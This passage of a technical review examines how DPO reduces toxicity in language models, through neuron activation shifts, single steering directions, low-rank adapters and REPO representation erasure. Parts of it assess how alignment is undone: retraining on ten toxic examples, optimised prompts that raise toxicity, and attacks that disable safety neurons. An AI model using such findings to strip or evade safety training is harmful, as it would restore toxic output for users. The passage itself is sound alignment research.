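If DPO adjusted every neuron according to its value vector, activation would drop more in neurons more aligned with toxicity. Yang and colleagues tested this by correlating each neuron's drop in activation with its cosine similarity to the probe. The correlation was 0.004 in GPT-2 and Gemma, 0.003 in Mistral and 0.001 in Llama. They conclude that the shifts are "largely random".

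This result is awkward for their own account. Let $s_i$ be the drop in neuron $i$'s activation, so that $\Delta_i \approx s_i a_i$. The average projection change over all neurons is then

$$\overline{\Delta} \approx \bar{s}\,\bar{a} + r\,\sigma_s\,\sigma_a$$

where bars denote averages, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between $s_i$ and $a_i$. Yang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the value vector, but the two correlations should be close if the lengths are similar.

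With $N$ neurons, purely random changes would typically give a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, which is 0.003 for GPT-2's 98,304 neurons and 0.0015 for the 458,752 in Llama or Mistral. The measured correlations are about that size, and only Mistral's is statistically significant at the 5% level, by a small margin. The second term is therefore hardly larger than chance would produce.

The first term could still be important. If activations shift in one direction throughout the network, and value vectors point on average towards or away from the probe, the projection can fall without any neuron-by-neuron targeting. Yang and colleagues don't report the value vectors' average alignment with the probe, so we can't calculate this term.

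Toxicity could also fall in other ways while the correlation stays near zero. A correlation over all neurons depends mostly on the bulk of them, so a few hundred neurons with large effects would barely change it. The activations are also averages, which can hide a neuron that stops spiking just before an insult. The near-zero correlation is evidence against the idea that DPO adjusts each neuron in proportion to its toxicity, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of distributed change.

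A second correlation helps to explain the sizes of the groups. The drop in activation is positively correlated with the activation before DPO, which means that activations tend to move towards zero. This correlation is 0.033 in Llama, 0.098 in Gemma, 0.263 in GPT-2 and 0.347 in Mistral. TP and AN are the two groups whose activations move towards zero, so a general shrinkage would enlarge them. Their combined share of the toxicity-reducing neurons rises in the same order, from 51% in Llama to 57% in Gemma, 58% in GPT-2 and 60% in Mistral. Yang and colleagues attribute the correlation to regression to the mean, a statistical effect in which extreme measurements tend to be less extreme the second time. If they are right, we can learn little about toxicity from the prominence of TP and AN.

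Repeating the training would show how much of the change is noise, since random shifts should differ from run to run. Chen and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds and found that the neurons with the largest changes overlapped by more than 95%. However, their training could only scale activations, which changes strongly firing neurons the most in every run, so ordinary DPO might be less consistent.

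Sepahvand and colleagues mapped a small GPT-2 model and found that DPO's changes were weak and extended over many tokens and layers. This is some independent evidence that the changes are spread out.

### Changing activations by 1%

Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without training. Their method needs only the toxicity probe and the activations of the original model. It lowers the activation of toxic-aligned neurons and raises that of anti-toxic ones, each by a small fraction $\alpha$ of its size:

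$$m_i^{\text{edit}} = m_i - \alpha\,|m_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(a_i)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a toxic-aligned neuron's activation falls from 2 to 1.98, and an anti-toxic neuron's rises from −0.05 to −0.0495, so every edited neuron adds slightly less toxicity. Yang and colleagues preferred to edit 55% of the neurons, ranked by cosine similarity with the probe, because they considered this the best compromise between low toxicity and good text.

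| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after editing | F1 before | F1 after DPO | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit reduces toxicity as much as DPO does in Llama and more in the other three models. Perplexity is also better than after DPO in all four. But F1 is worse in every model, by 5% in GPT-2 and 13% in Llama compared with the original model, which seems more than slight. Editing 80% of the neurons reduces toxicity to 0.045 in Llama and 0.038 in Mistral, but lowers F1 further, to 0.186 and 0.179.

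Changes of 1% can add up to a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose 250,000 neurons each change the projection by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The total change is $250{,}000\,\varepsilon$ if every neuron lowers the projection, but typically only around $500\,\varepsilon$ if the signs are random. This could explain how the edit lowers toxicity more than DPO in most of the models while changing activations less on average.

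Other results in the paper don't fit this explanation. Changing 50% of the neurons by 5% should push much harder against the probe than changing 55% of them by 1%. Yet it reduced toxicity less in all four models, and Mistral's score was 0.264 instead of 0.125. When Yang and colleagues instead edited the 55% of neurons with the weakest activations, again by 1%, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 0.111, about half the score they got by ranking neurons by alignment. Such small changes to barely active neurons are surprisingly effective. Perhaps the changes compound in later layers in a way that the projection doesn't measure, or perhaps the edit they ran differs from the one they described. They released their code, so someone could check.

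The method also works without a probe. Yang and colleagues took the average token vector of five swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They used this direction to edit 60% of the neurons by 1%, which lowered toxicity to between 0.162 and 0.258, depending on the model. This ten-word direction does nearly as well as a probe trained on half a million comments. That suggests the edit works largely by making swear words less likely, and it may do less to reduce hostility expressed in polite language.

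Yang and colleagues present the success of the edit as validation of their account of DPO. The edit shows that many small, coordinated changes are enough to lower toxicity, but not that DPO lowers it the same way. Subtracting the probe at the last layer also lowers toxicity, and nobody concludes that DPO works like that. More importantly, the edit moves every chosen neuron away from toxicity, while DPO moves 42% to 48% of neurons towards it and shows almost no relation between a neuron's shift and its alignment. Comparing the internal states and outputs of the edited and DPO-trained models prompt by prompt would be a better test of whether the edit imitates DPO.

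### More than one toxic direction

So far we have treated toxicity as a single direction, but slurs, mild insults and sexual remarks may each have their own. Yang and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 with the same singular value decomposition that Lee and colleagues used. They found that the first three directions correspond to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, and that 74.7% of value vectors point towards at least one of these directions and away from another.

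Such a neuron has no clear place in the four groups. Suppose its value vector has a component of +0.2 along the swear-word direction and −0.1 along the direction for mild insults. If its activation falls by 0.1, it writes 0.02 less along the first and 0.01 more along the second. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had mixed changes like this. Yang and colleagues couldn't form consistent groups with three directions, so they kept the single probe.

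The figure of 74.7% is about what one would expect by chance, so it is not evidence that toxicity is complicated. If a value vector is equally likely to point towards or away from each of three directions, independently, the probability that all three signs agree is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, so 75% of vectors will have conflicting signs. The same calculation applies to the 74.3%. Most value vectors in GPT-2 evidently have no systematic relation to these three directions.

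The single probe has this problem too. Any direction divides the value vectors into those that point towards it and those that point away, so even a vector almost perpendicular to the probe gets a label. The labels "toxic-aligned" and "anti-toxic" may therefore mean very little for most neurons. The patching results don't depend on these labels, because patching measures the neurons' combined effect, but they give no reason to think that each neuron has a toxic or anti-toxic role.

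A neuron-level analysis may still be possible with several directions. One could measure how much each neuron's change affects the toxicity of the output and add up the effects, without requiring the signs to agree. Conflicting signs matter less for editing weights, because an edit can remove several directions at once without sorting any neurons.

### Does thinly spread mean shallow?

Yang and colleagues infer from the distributed changes that DPO only thinly masks a model's harmful capabilities, so a small disruption anywhere in the network could bring the toxicity back. They suggest that regularisation, which preserves language quality, also spreads the changes thinly and so makes the safety shallow. They didn't train with weaker regularisation to test this, and they didn't disrupt random parts of the DPO-trained models to see whether toxicity returned.

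Spreading an effect over many neurons should, by itself, make it less vulnerable to small local damage. If GPT-2's toxicity reduction came equally from 57,501 neurons, disabling 1,000 of them at random would remove less than 2% of it, whereas disabling seven neurons would remove all of it if it came only from those seven.

The effect could also be fragile because DPO may leave only a small margin between toxic and harmless words. If a swear word scores just 0.1 points below a harmless alternative, a minor change anywhere in the model could reverse their order. A distributed effect is also vulnerable to disruptions that push thousands of neurons in the same direction at once, as further training can. Neither risk depends on how many neurons contribute to the effect, and measuring activation shifts doesn't reveal the size of the margin.

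Engineers working on refusals have tried to make safety more robust by spreading it over more neurons. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) switches off the neurons that contribute most to refusals and retrains the model to refuse without them, while disabling other neurons at random so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. *NeuronGuard* (2026) trains a model to refuse while its main safety neurons are set to zero, and updates the list as other neurons take over. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) prunes safety neurons and then uses DPO to rebuild the behaviour. It reports more resistance to several attacks that exploit safety's dependence on a few neurons, but acknowledges that its list of safety neurons may be incomplete.

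These methods defend against attackers who can edit the weights, and they train for redundancy, which ordinary DPO does not. A refusal mechanism distributed over 100 neurons can be robust or fragile. It is robust if each neuron can trigger a refusal alone, because an attacker has to disable all of them. It is fragile if each neuron supplies 1% of a signal that is barely strong enough, because disabling a few may then prevent the refusal. Measuring a DPO-trained model's toxicity while disabling increasingly large random sets of its neurons would show which case it resembles.

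## Does DPO work by adding one direction to the model's activations?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO changes a model in a very simple way. Whatever the prompt, it pushes the model's activations in the same direction:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{base}}(x) + \alpha v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its token scores. The vector $v$ is the same for every prompt, and $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves. A shift in one direction is compatible with a change spread over nearly all neurons, because all the neurons add to the same residual stream. The claim of a shared direction is stronger than the finding of an offset in GPT-2, because that offset is an average, which exists even if the activations shift in a different direction for every prompt.

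### The single-token case

The argument starts from the output layer. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred answers are single tokens, $y_w$ and $y_l$. The log-probability of a token is its score minus a normalizer, $h \cdot e_y - \log Z$. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so they share the normalizer and it cancels:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h \cdot u, \qquad u = e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$$

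If $c$ is the same gap in the reference model, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(h \cdot u - c))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h \cdot u - c)\big)\,u$$

The factor in front of $u$ is a single number, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to move the hidden state $h$ along $u$, towards the preferred token and away from the dispreferred one. For example, after "Holy", the swear word might score 10 and "cow" 8. If $u$ has a squared length of 4, adding $0.5u$ to $h$ raises the score of "cow" relative to the swear word by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, which makes the two words equally likely.

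The derivation is correct, but it describes the output layer of any language model of this kind, with or without DPO training. Raina and colleagues also computed the gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients were nearly parallel. The formula guarantees this for a single pair of tokens, so the result adds no evidence.

The gradient also describes how the hidden state should move, but training changes the weights. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had already proved that one step of gradient descent on a simple preference loss is equivalent to adding a vector to each layer. This vector is the average update over all training pairs. However, the proof applies the step directly to the activations, as if they were the trainable parameters. In real training, all prompts share the same weights, so a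 step that helps one prompt also changes the activations for others.

### What the experiments measured

Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$ on preference pairs from OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, two collections of rated assistant conversations. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the base model's final hidden state from the trained model's. The cosine similarity between each shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

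They also arranged the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, both in Llama-2-7B and in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In a layer-by-layer analysis, the first direction dominated most clearly in the upper layers, from about 22 to 30.

These cosines are strikingly high, since unrelated shifts in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines near zero. But a cosine of 0.94 is still an angle of 20 degrees, so the part of the shift perpendicular to the average is about a third of the shift's length, or 12% of its squared length. If the shifts are of similar length, the singular values imply that no other single direction holds more than 1% as much as the first, so the remaining 12% is spread over more than a dozen directions. The measured change is therefore one large shared movement plus many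 small prompt-specific ones, and we can't determine from the geometry how much the small ones matter for behaviour.

The measurement uses one hidden state per prompt. If that state comes from the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, some of the shared movement may reflect a general change in how the model starts its answers, because the training pairs teach a base model to reply like an assistant. Raina and colleagues don't compare DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which would teach the model to reply this way without preference comparisons.

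They then tested the direction by changing the models' hidden states. Adding increasing multiples of a vector to the base model's hidden states improved ratings from an automatic grader and lowered toxicity as measured by Perspective API. The gains levelled off at moderate strength, and beyond that the answers overlapped less with the reference texts. Subtracting a vector from the trained model's hidden states had the opposite effect, and at about full strength the output nearly matched the base model's.

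If the subtracted vector is the average shift, subtracting it restores the average hidden state by construction. The behaviour need not return as well, so its return suggests that prompt-specific shifts contribute little to these particular scores.

*D-STEER* uses the same symbol for three different definitions of the steering direction: the embedding difference $u$ for a pair of answers, the average of those differences over the dataset, and the average shift in hidden states. These vectors may not point the same way. If the addition test used the embedding difference from each prompt's own answers, it merely raised the score of the answer that the graders preferred, and the improvement would show little about DPO.

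If $\alpha$ were constant, DPO would give each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty on every prompt, much like subtracting the toxicity probe at the last layer. This could make swear words rarer, but it would distinguish harmful from harmless requests only to the extent that the base model already leaned towards refusing the harmful ones.

Raina and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to depend on the prompt. In that case, much of what the model has learned may be *when* to move along $v$ and how far. Cosine similarity can't measure this because it ignores length.

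### Behaving and believing

None of the experiments in *D-STEER* measure belief, although its subtitle says that preference alignment techniques "learn to behave, not to believe". Raina and colleagues measured hidden states, automatic ratings, toxicity, word overlap and benchmark performance, and they infer the absence of belief from the simple geometry of the change.

That inference assumes that a change of belief would require movement in many directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence against this assumption. It studied tasks that test whether a model can use information that its fine-tuning data only implied. Except on tasks with hidden triggers, adding a single trained vector worked as well as fine-tuning with an adapter, or better. These tasks don't involve preference training, and a model may use information without believing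 it. Still, a model can learn something that generalizes well beyond its training examples through one added vector.

The premise also fails in the opposite case. Training a model to write in ten literary styles would probably shift its activations along many directions without changing which claims it represents as true.

Being able to reverse DPO by subtracting a vector doesn't prove that DPO works by adding one direction, either. After any kind of training, even training that teaches the model new knowledge, subtracting the full change in hidden states recovers the base model exactly. The only unusual result here is that subtracting one average vector nearly does the same.

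One could test something closer to belief by checking whether the model's judgments about harm stay consistent across paraphrases, counterfactual cases and questions unlike the training data. Raina and colleagues list this stability as a goal for future methods but didn't measure whether DPO lacks it. Their results support a claim about geometry, and "not to believe" is an interpretation of that claim.

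### When the token pairs vary

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, accept the single-token identity but point out that it doesn't imply a common direction across pairs. The gradient for each pair is parallel to that pair's $u$, which depends on the two tokens. One pair may favour "cow" over a swear word and another "sorry" over "sure", and their $u$ vectors need not point the same way.

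If the embedding differences of 100 pairs were equal in length and at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ with their average. To reach 0.94, the part that the pairs share must be nearly three times as long as the part unique to each. This is much more plausible for toxicity data, where many dispreferred answers contain the same few swear words, than for general assistant conversations.

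Whole answers complicate things further. As Jafari and colleagues note, the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first differ. After that, the model is reading two different texts, so the hidden states differ and the normalizers no longer cancel. At a later position $t$ of the preferred answer, the direction that raises the log-probability of its next token is

$$e_{y_t} - \sum_{w} p(w)\, e_w$$

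which is the token's own vector minus the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. This direction changes with every token and every context.

The objection invalidates the derivation of a shared vector, but not the measured cosine similarities. If anything, it makes them more surprising, because the formula offered to explain them is not enough on its own.

*MetaSteer* also shows DPO producing less uniform shifts. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train adapters on the attention layers, with preference pairs that covered many concepts. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift with a conventional steering vector, computed by contrasting activations on desired and undesired text. Across six models, the two matched more closely for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for subtler ones, such as how to frame an argument. The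 researchers acknowledge that a poor match with this vector doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. But the number of directions DPO needs probably depends on how many different things the model learns from the preference data.

### Adapters that build in low rank

Many people fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. The correction is a sum of $r$ simple terms, and its effect on an input $x$ is

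$$\Delta W x = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$$

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as steering, where the vectors $b_i$ are fixed directions and the numbers $a_i \cdot x$ set how strongly each input moves along them. With $r = 1$, the matrix can change its output only along $b_1$, whatever the training data contain, so finding a single direction there would not be evidence about preferences.

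*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, analyzes when this also holds in the residual stream, using a simplified transformer with linear attention and rank-one adapters. An attention head's value and output matrices determine what it writes, and its query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it reads from. The paper proves that rank-one updates to the value or output matrices make every shift lie along one fixed direction, regardless of the data.

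Updates to the query or key matrices instead change how much weight each earlier token gets, so the resulting shift is a new mixture of those tokens' value vectors and depends on the context. In experiments, these updates produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect. When all the attention matrices were trainable, both kinds of update contributed, but their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

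Raina and colleagues don't say whether they trained an adapter or the full model. An adapter of moderate rank wouldn't force the shifts into a single direction, but it could concentrate them more than full training would.

In *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu (2026) trained higher-rank adapters ($r = 128$) on four models from the open Pythia family, using 2,000 examples from Anthropic's HH data. Basu then measured the stable rank of the weight changes, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The average was about 3.6 and hardly varied between the 70-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter models.

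The stable rank of 3.6 is far below the adapter's limit of 128, so the adapter's size alone doesn't explain it. The weight change still isn't close to a single direction, because the largest direction holds only about 28% of its squared size. These figures don't contradict those in *D-STEER*, which describe hidden states rather than weight matrices. A weight change with many directions can still shift hidden states in similar ways if the inputs have a lot in common.

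More importantly, low stable rank doesn't seem to be specific to DPO. Basu also trained adapters to predict the preferred answers as ordinary text, without showing them the dispreferred ones. Their stable rank was about as low as with DPO, and their main directions overlapped with those from DPO three to five times as much as expected by chance. Stable rank also didn't track how strongly the five DPO-trained models favoured preferred answers. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the loss was still falling when training stopped, so the rank might have changed with longer training. Still, low rank looks like a feature of short fine-tuning runs in general, and it would be a poor measure of how deep alignment goes.

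### Other evidence of concentration

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reports that the effect of preference training in Llama 3.2 1B is concentrated in the middle of the network. Chaudhury copied hidden states from the Instruct version into the base version, one layer at a time, on 80 preference pairs, then used a sparse regression to relate the size of each layer's change to the gain in preference for the better answer. Only layer 8 of the 16 had a nonzero coefficient. In a further test, four components of the layer-9 activations reproduced the whole effect, with a score of 161.6 against 160.3 for the full activations.

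This is weak evidence about DPO. It compares a base model with a finished chat model, so it includes the effects of everything Meta did in between. The regression method favours a single layer whenever neighbouring layers carry similar information, as they do in a residual stream. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative (−0.18), so larger changes there went with smaller gains. The four components summarize the tuned model's activations as a whole, not how training changed them, and activations can be highly concentrated in a few directions before any preference training.

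In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether one vector is enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as code comments or flattery. They froze the language model and trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken particular features at each token in layer 12. They trained the adapter with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

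This table gives the preference loss for Gemma-2-2B on held-out pairs, where lower is better.

| Change to the model | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.99 |
| Best fixed vector computed from activations | 5.64 |
| Best fixed vector computed from features | 5.39 |
| Adapter that depends on the input | 2.58 |
| Same adapter without its "alignment" features | 2.63 |
| Same adapter without its "style" features | 5.12 |
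| SimPO training of the whole model | 2.19 |

The best fixed vector achieves a third of the reduction that full training does. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a single vector can't represent everything that a varied preference dataset rewards. But they built their vectors by averaging the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and an optimized vector might do better. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to train one directly on preference pairs, but Ferrao and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison.

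The adapter changed an average of 95 features per token out of a dictionary of about 65,000, partly because its training penalized the use of many features. Removing the style features (punctuation, lists and other formatting) undid most of the improvement, while removing the alignment features (honesty, ethics, safety and similar concepts) hardly changed the loss. The contrast was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style features and to 2.67 without the alignment features.

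This shows that a model can satisfy a preference objective largely through presentation, which gives the word "behave" some measurable meaning. But the adapters also badly damaged the text. The 2B model began to run words together, and its win rate in a standard comparison of answers fell from 8.5% to 1.0%. Given this damage and the lack of a KL penalty, the adapters may exploit formatting far more than ordinary DPO does.

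### Many neurons, one direction

The number of neurons that DPO changes does not determine the number of directions in which the residual stream moves. GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP neurons all write into a space of 1,024 dimensions, and for any one prompt, their changes add up to a single vector.

That vector can have a clear direction even when the individual changes seem to have none. Suppose each neuron's contribution changes by 0.05 units along $v$ and by 1 unit in a random direction perpendicular to it. Each change is then 87 degrees away from $v$. But the parts along $v$ add up to about 4,900 units, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 310, so the total is within 4 degrees of $v$.

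*D-STEER* needs more than this, because different prompts have to shift in the *same* direction. Small weight changes can bring that about. Let $m_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on token $x$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream on training token $j$. One step of gradient descent changes the neuron's value vector by $-\eta \sum_j m_i(j)\, g_j$. If the activations themselves stay the same, the layer's output on a new token $x$ changes by

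$$\sum_i m_i(x)\,\Delta v_i = -\eta \sum_j \Big[\sum_i m_i(x)\, m_i(j)\Big]\, g_j$$

The bracket measures how similar the neurons' activations are on the new token and on the training token. If most neurons stay near their usual level regardless of the text, the bracket is roughly the same number $K$ for every pair of tokens. The shift is then close to $-\eta K \sum_j g_j$ for every prompt.

This suggests an answer to the objection in *MetaSteer*. Even if the training pairs pull in many different directions, each new prompt receives the same sum of those pulls. Other optimizers change the formula, but changing a value vector still produces a steady shift if its activation is steady across prompts. Attention heads and changes in activation add terms that may vary more with the prompt.

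The argument suits GPT-2 especially well because most of its neurons usually have slightly negative activations. Whether it explains the cosines in Llama-2-7B depends on how steady the activations in its gated layers are. The argument also applies to any fine-tuning with small updates, which is consistent with the similarity between preference training and ordinary training in the Pythia models. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives a related general result, a first-order equivalence between changing a model's weights and adding vectors to its activations.

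The distributed account and the steering account are therefore compatible in principle. Yang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts, so their data can't show whether the neurons change in the same proportions across prompts. In Lee and colleagues' layer-19 plot, individual prompts move in parallel, which suggests that their shifts share a large component in GPT-2. Computing the singular values of those shifts would show how large it is. Replacing each prompt's shift with the average shift and scoring the generated text for toxicity would show whether the differences between prompts' shifts affect toxicity.

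## Can training remove toxic representations instead of avoiding them?

DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost untouched. Sepahvand and colleagues designed another training method, representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO), to remove what makes toxic text possible, and compared it with DPO on the toxicity pairs that Lee and colleagues built. GPT-2 medium resists prompts optimised to elicit toxic text far better after REPO than after DPO. But retraining on ten toxic examples brings back more than a quarter of the toxicity that REPO had removed, so REPO doesn't fully erase what makes toxic text possible either.

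### How would we know that toxicity is gone?

The simplest test, checking whether the weights that promote toxic words have changed, tells us little. REPO moves the model's weights further than DPO does, especially from the middle of the network onwards. Yet the key and value vectors of the 2,000 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe barely change direction, with cosine similarities to their old values very close to 1. If intact value vectors were enough to classify DPO as a bypass, REPO would have to be classified the same way.

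A stricter test is whether a probe can still read toxicity from the model's internal states. The probe has to be trained after the edit, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, approximated by dialect, from an adversary that tried to predict it from the network's states. The adversary ended up at 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. But when they froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets held out from the adversarial training. Some information about race was therefore still in the network's states, even though the original adversary could not read it.

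The most demanding test of removal is retraining, because if a little fine-tuning restores a behaviour, the model probably still had most of what it needed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this test to models that were supposed to have forgotten certain facts. They fine-tuned the models on some of those facts, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

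Retraining results are harder to interpret for toxicity than for facts such as dates. Learning one date doesn't teach a model another, but a model that has never seen a swear word could learn from a few examples to swear everywhere. A rise in toxicity after retraining on toxic text therefore combines recovered and newly learned toxicity. Comparing it with the rise in a similar model that had never seen toxic text would separate the two. Retraining on harmless text avoids teaching new toxicity, so any that returns must already have been in the model.

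Any test for removal should use inputs that differ from those in training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that 77% to 87% of the models produced by loss-based unlearning still showed the knowledge they were trained to unlearn when questions were reworded. Methods that edit the weights directly generalised better across phrasings but damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep.

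How far training moves the weights may also affect whether it removes toxic representations. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) interpolated linearly between models' original and unlearned weights. Along this path, the models stopped reproducing the target text early, while the underlying knowledge faded only later. If toxicity behaves like factual knowledge, a short DPO run with a low learning rate may end in the early phase, when the model has stopped producing toxic text but still has the underlying representations, but nobody has tested this.

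### How REPO works

REPO uses the same pairs as DPO, a benign and a toxic continuation of each prompt, but its loss compares internal states as well as output probabilities. It attaches a small classifier, the discriminator, to the last transformer block. For every token, the discriminator looks at the residual stream and guesses whether the token comes from a toxic or a benign sequence. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the language model learns to make it fail:

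$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's average error, and the minus sign means that the language model is trained to increase it. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is 0.105. If it can only guess, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the KL divergence between the model and its frozen original on benign text, averaged over tokens. Without this term, the model could increase the discriminator's error by making all its own states identical and useless. For GPT-2, Sepahvand and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which puts most of the weight on erasure.

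A gradient reversal layer between the language model and the discriminator lets both train at once. It passes the model's hidden states forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. As the discriminator learns to tell toxic states from benign ones, the reversed gradient pushes the language model to remove the difference between them.

The last block is a natural place for this because the token scores are a linear function of its output. The discriminator only makes toxic states as a group hard to tell from benign states as a group. It doesn't force the state after an insult to be identical to the state after a polite phrase, which would make the model continue both in the same way.

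Erasure in the last block is also weak evidence of erasure in earlier layers. On one sample prompt in the small GPT-2, a map of REPO's changes shows them almost entirely on toxic tokens and mostly in the deeper layers. To change the states of toxic tokens but not others, the network must carry some signal that distinguishes them. REPO may therefore depend on earlier layers continuing to represent toxicity.

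In the small GPT-2, giving the discriminator averages over several tokens spread the changes to neighbouring tokens and worsened the balance between low toxicity and good text. With a linear discriminator, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only to 0.240, compared with 0.191 for the usual two-layer version. Training against a linear classifier evidently leaves some information about toxicity that a more flexible classifier can detect.

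That is a good reason to train a new probe, with at least two layers, on the finished model at several depths. Sepahvand and colleagues don't report one. REPO relies on the same kind of adversary that gave misleading results in the tweet experiments, so its central claim, that toxic information is no longer readable, remains untested. The paper does show that REPO makes toxic text much harder for the model to predict. In the small GPT-2, perplexity rose from 18.1 to 70.8 on toxic continuations and changed little on benign ones.

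### Trying to bring the toxicity back

Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B with each method, then tried to reverse the effect in several ways. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, scored with Perspective API.

| Test | GPT-2, DPO | GPT-2, REPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
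| Retrained on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Retrained on benign examples | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Optimised prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| Mean shift projected out | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

In GPT-2, retraining on ten toxic examples undoes 46% of DPO's reduction in toxicity and 29% of REPO's. REPO does better, but both models either kept much of their ability to produce toxic text or learned it quickly, and we can't tell which without a control that never saw toxic text. Retraining on benign text undoes only 4% of DPO's reduction, so DPO's effect on GPT-2 mostly survives a short run of training on non-toxic text.

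One row of the Gemma retraining figures may contain a copying error. DPO has the same score, 0.304, after toxic and after benign retraining, and its two scores on the training pairs also match each other. It is unlikely that both matches are coincidences.

The methods differ most under optimised prompts, which an automatic search tailors to each model using the original model as a guide. These prompts raise the DPO-trained GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.660, well above the original model's 0.513 without an attack. The original model has no score under the same attack, so, as with the scaled key vectors, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from undoing DPO and how much from adding toxicity on top of it.

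The toxicity score of the REPO model hardly changes under the same attack, at 0.208. That is an impressive result, but an attack can fail even when toxic representations remain. Retraining the same model on just ten examples raises its score to 0.294, so at least one way of restoring toxic output takes little training.

DPO itself is much more robust in Gemma, where optimised prompts undo only 10% of the reduction in toxicity, so the DPO loss alone can't explain the weakness in GPT-2. The two DPO runs also used different training settings. For Gemma, Sepahvand and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights, used a learning rate ten times as high, and set $\beta$ to 0.2 instead of 0.5. One of these differences may have made DPO more robust, or the prompt search may work less well on Gemma.

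The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because REPO's was five times as high as DPO's in both models. Sepahvand and colleagues point to earlier work in which models that moved further from their original weights were harder to retrain, and suggest that this helps explain REPO's robustness. But a higher learning rate could produce some of that distance under any objective. A fairer test would train DPO until its weights had moved as far as REPO's, at a similar perplexity.

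Neither a high learning rate nor a loss computed on internal states is enough by itself to explain REPO's robustness. Circuit breakers, another method that changes representations directly, used a learning rate ten times REPO's in GPT-2 medium. Retraining on ten toxic examples raised that model's toxicity score from 0.332 to 0.678. The score for RMU, a third representation method, rose from 0.363 to 0.463. Both models were more toxic than the DPO model before and after retraining.

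### What the projection test says about a single direction

The last row of the table bears on the claim by Raina and colleagues that DPO shifts activations in one fixed direction. For each transformer block, Sepahvand and colleagues took the average difference between the original and trained models' states on toxic text. If $\hat d$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the test removes it from every state $h$ while the trained model generates text:

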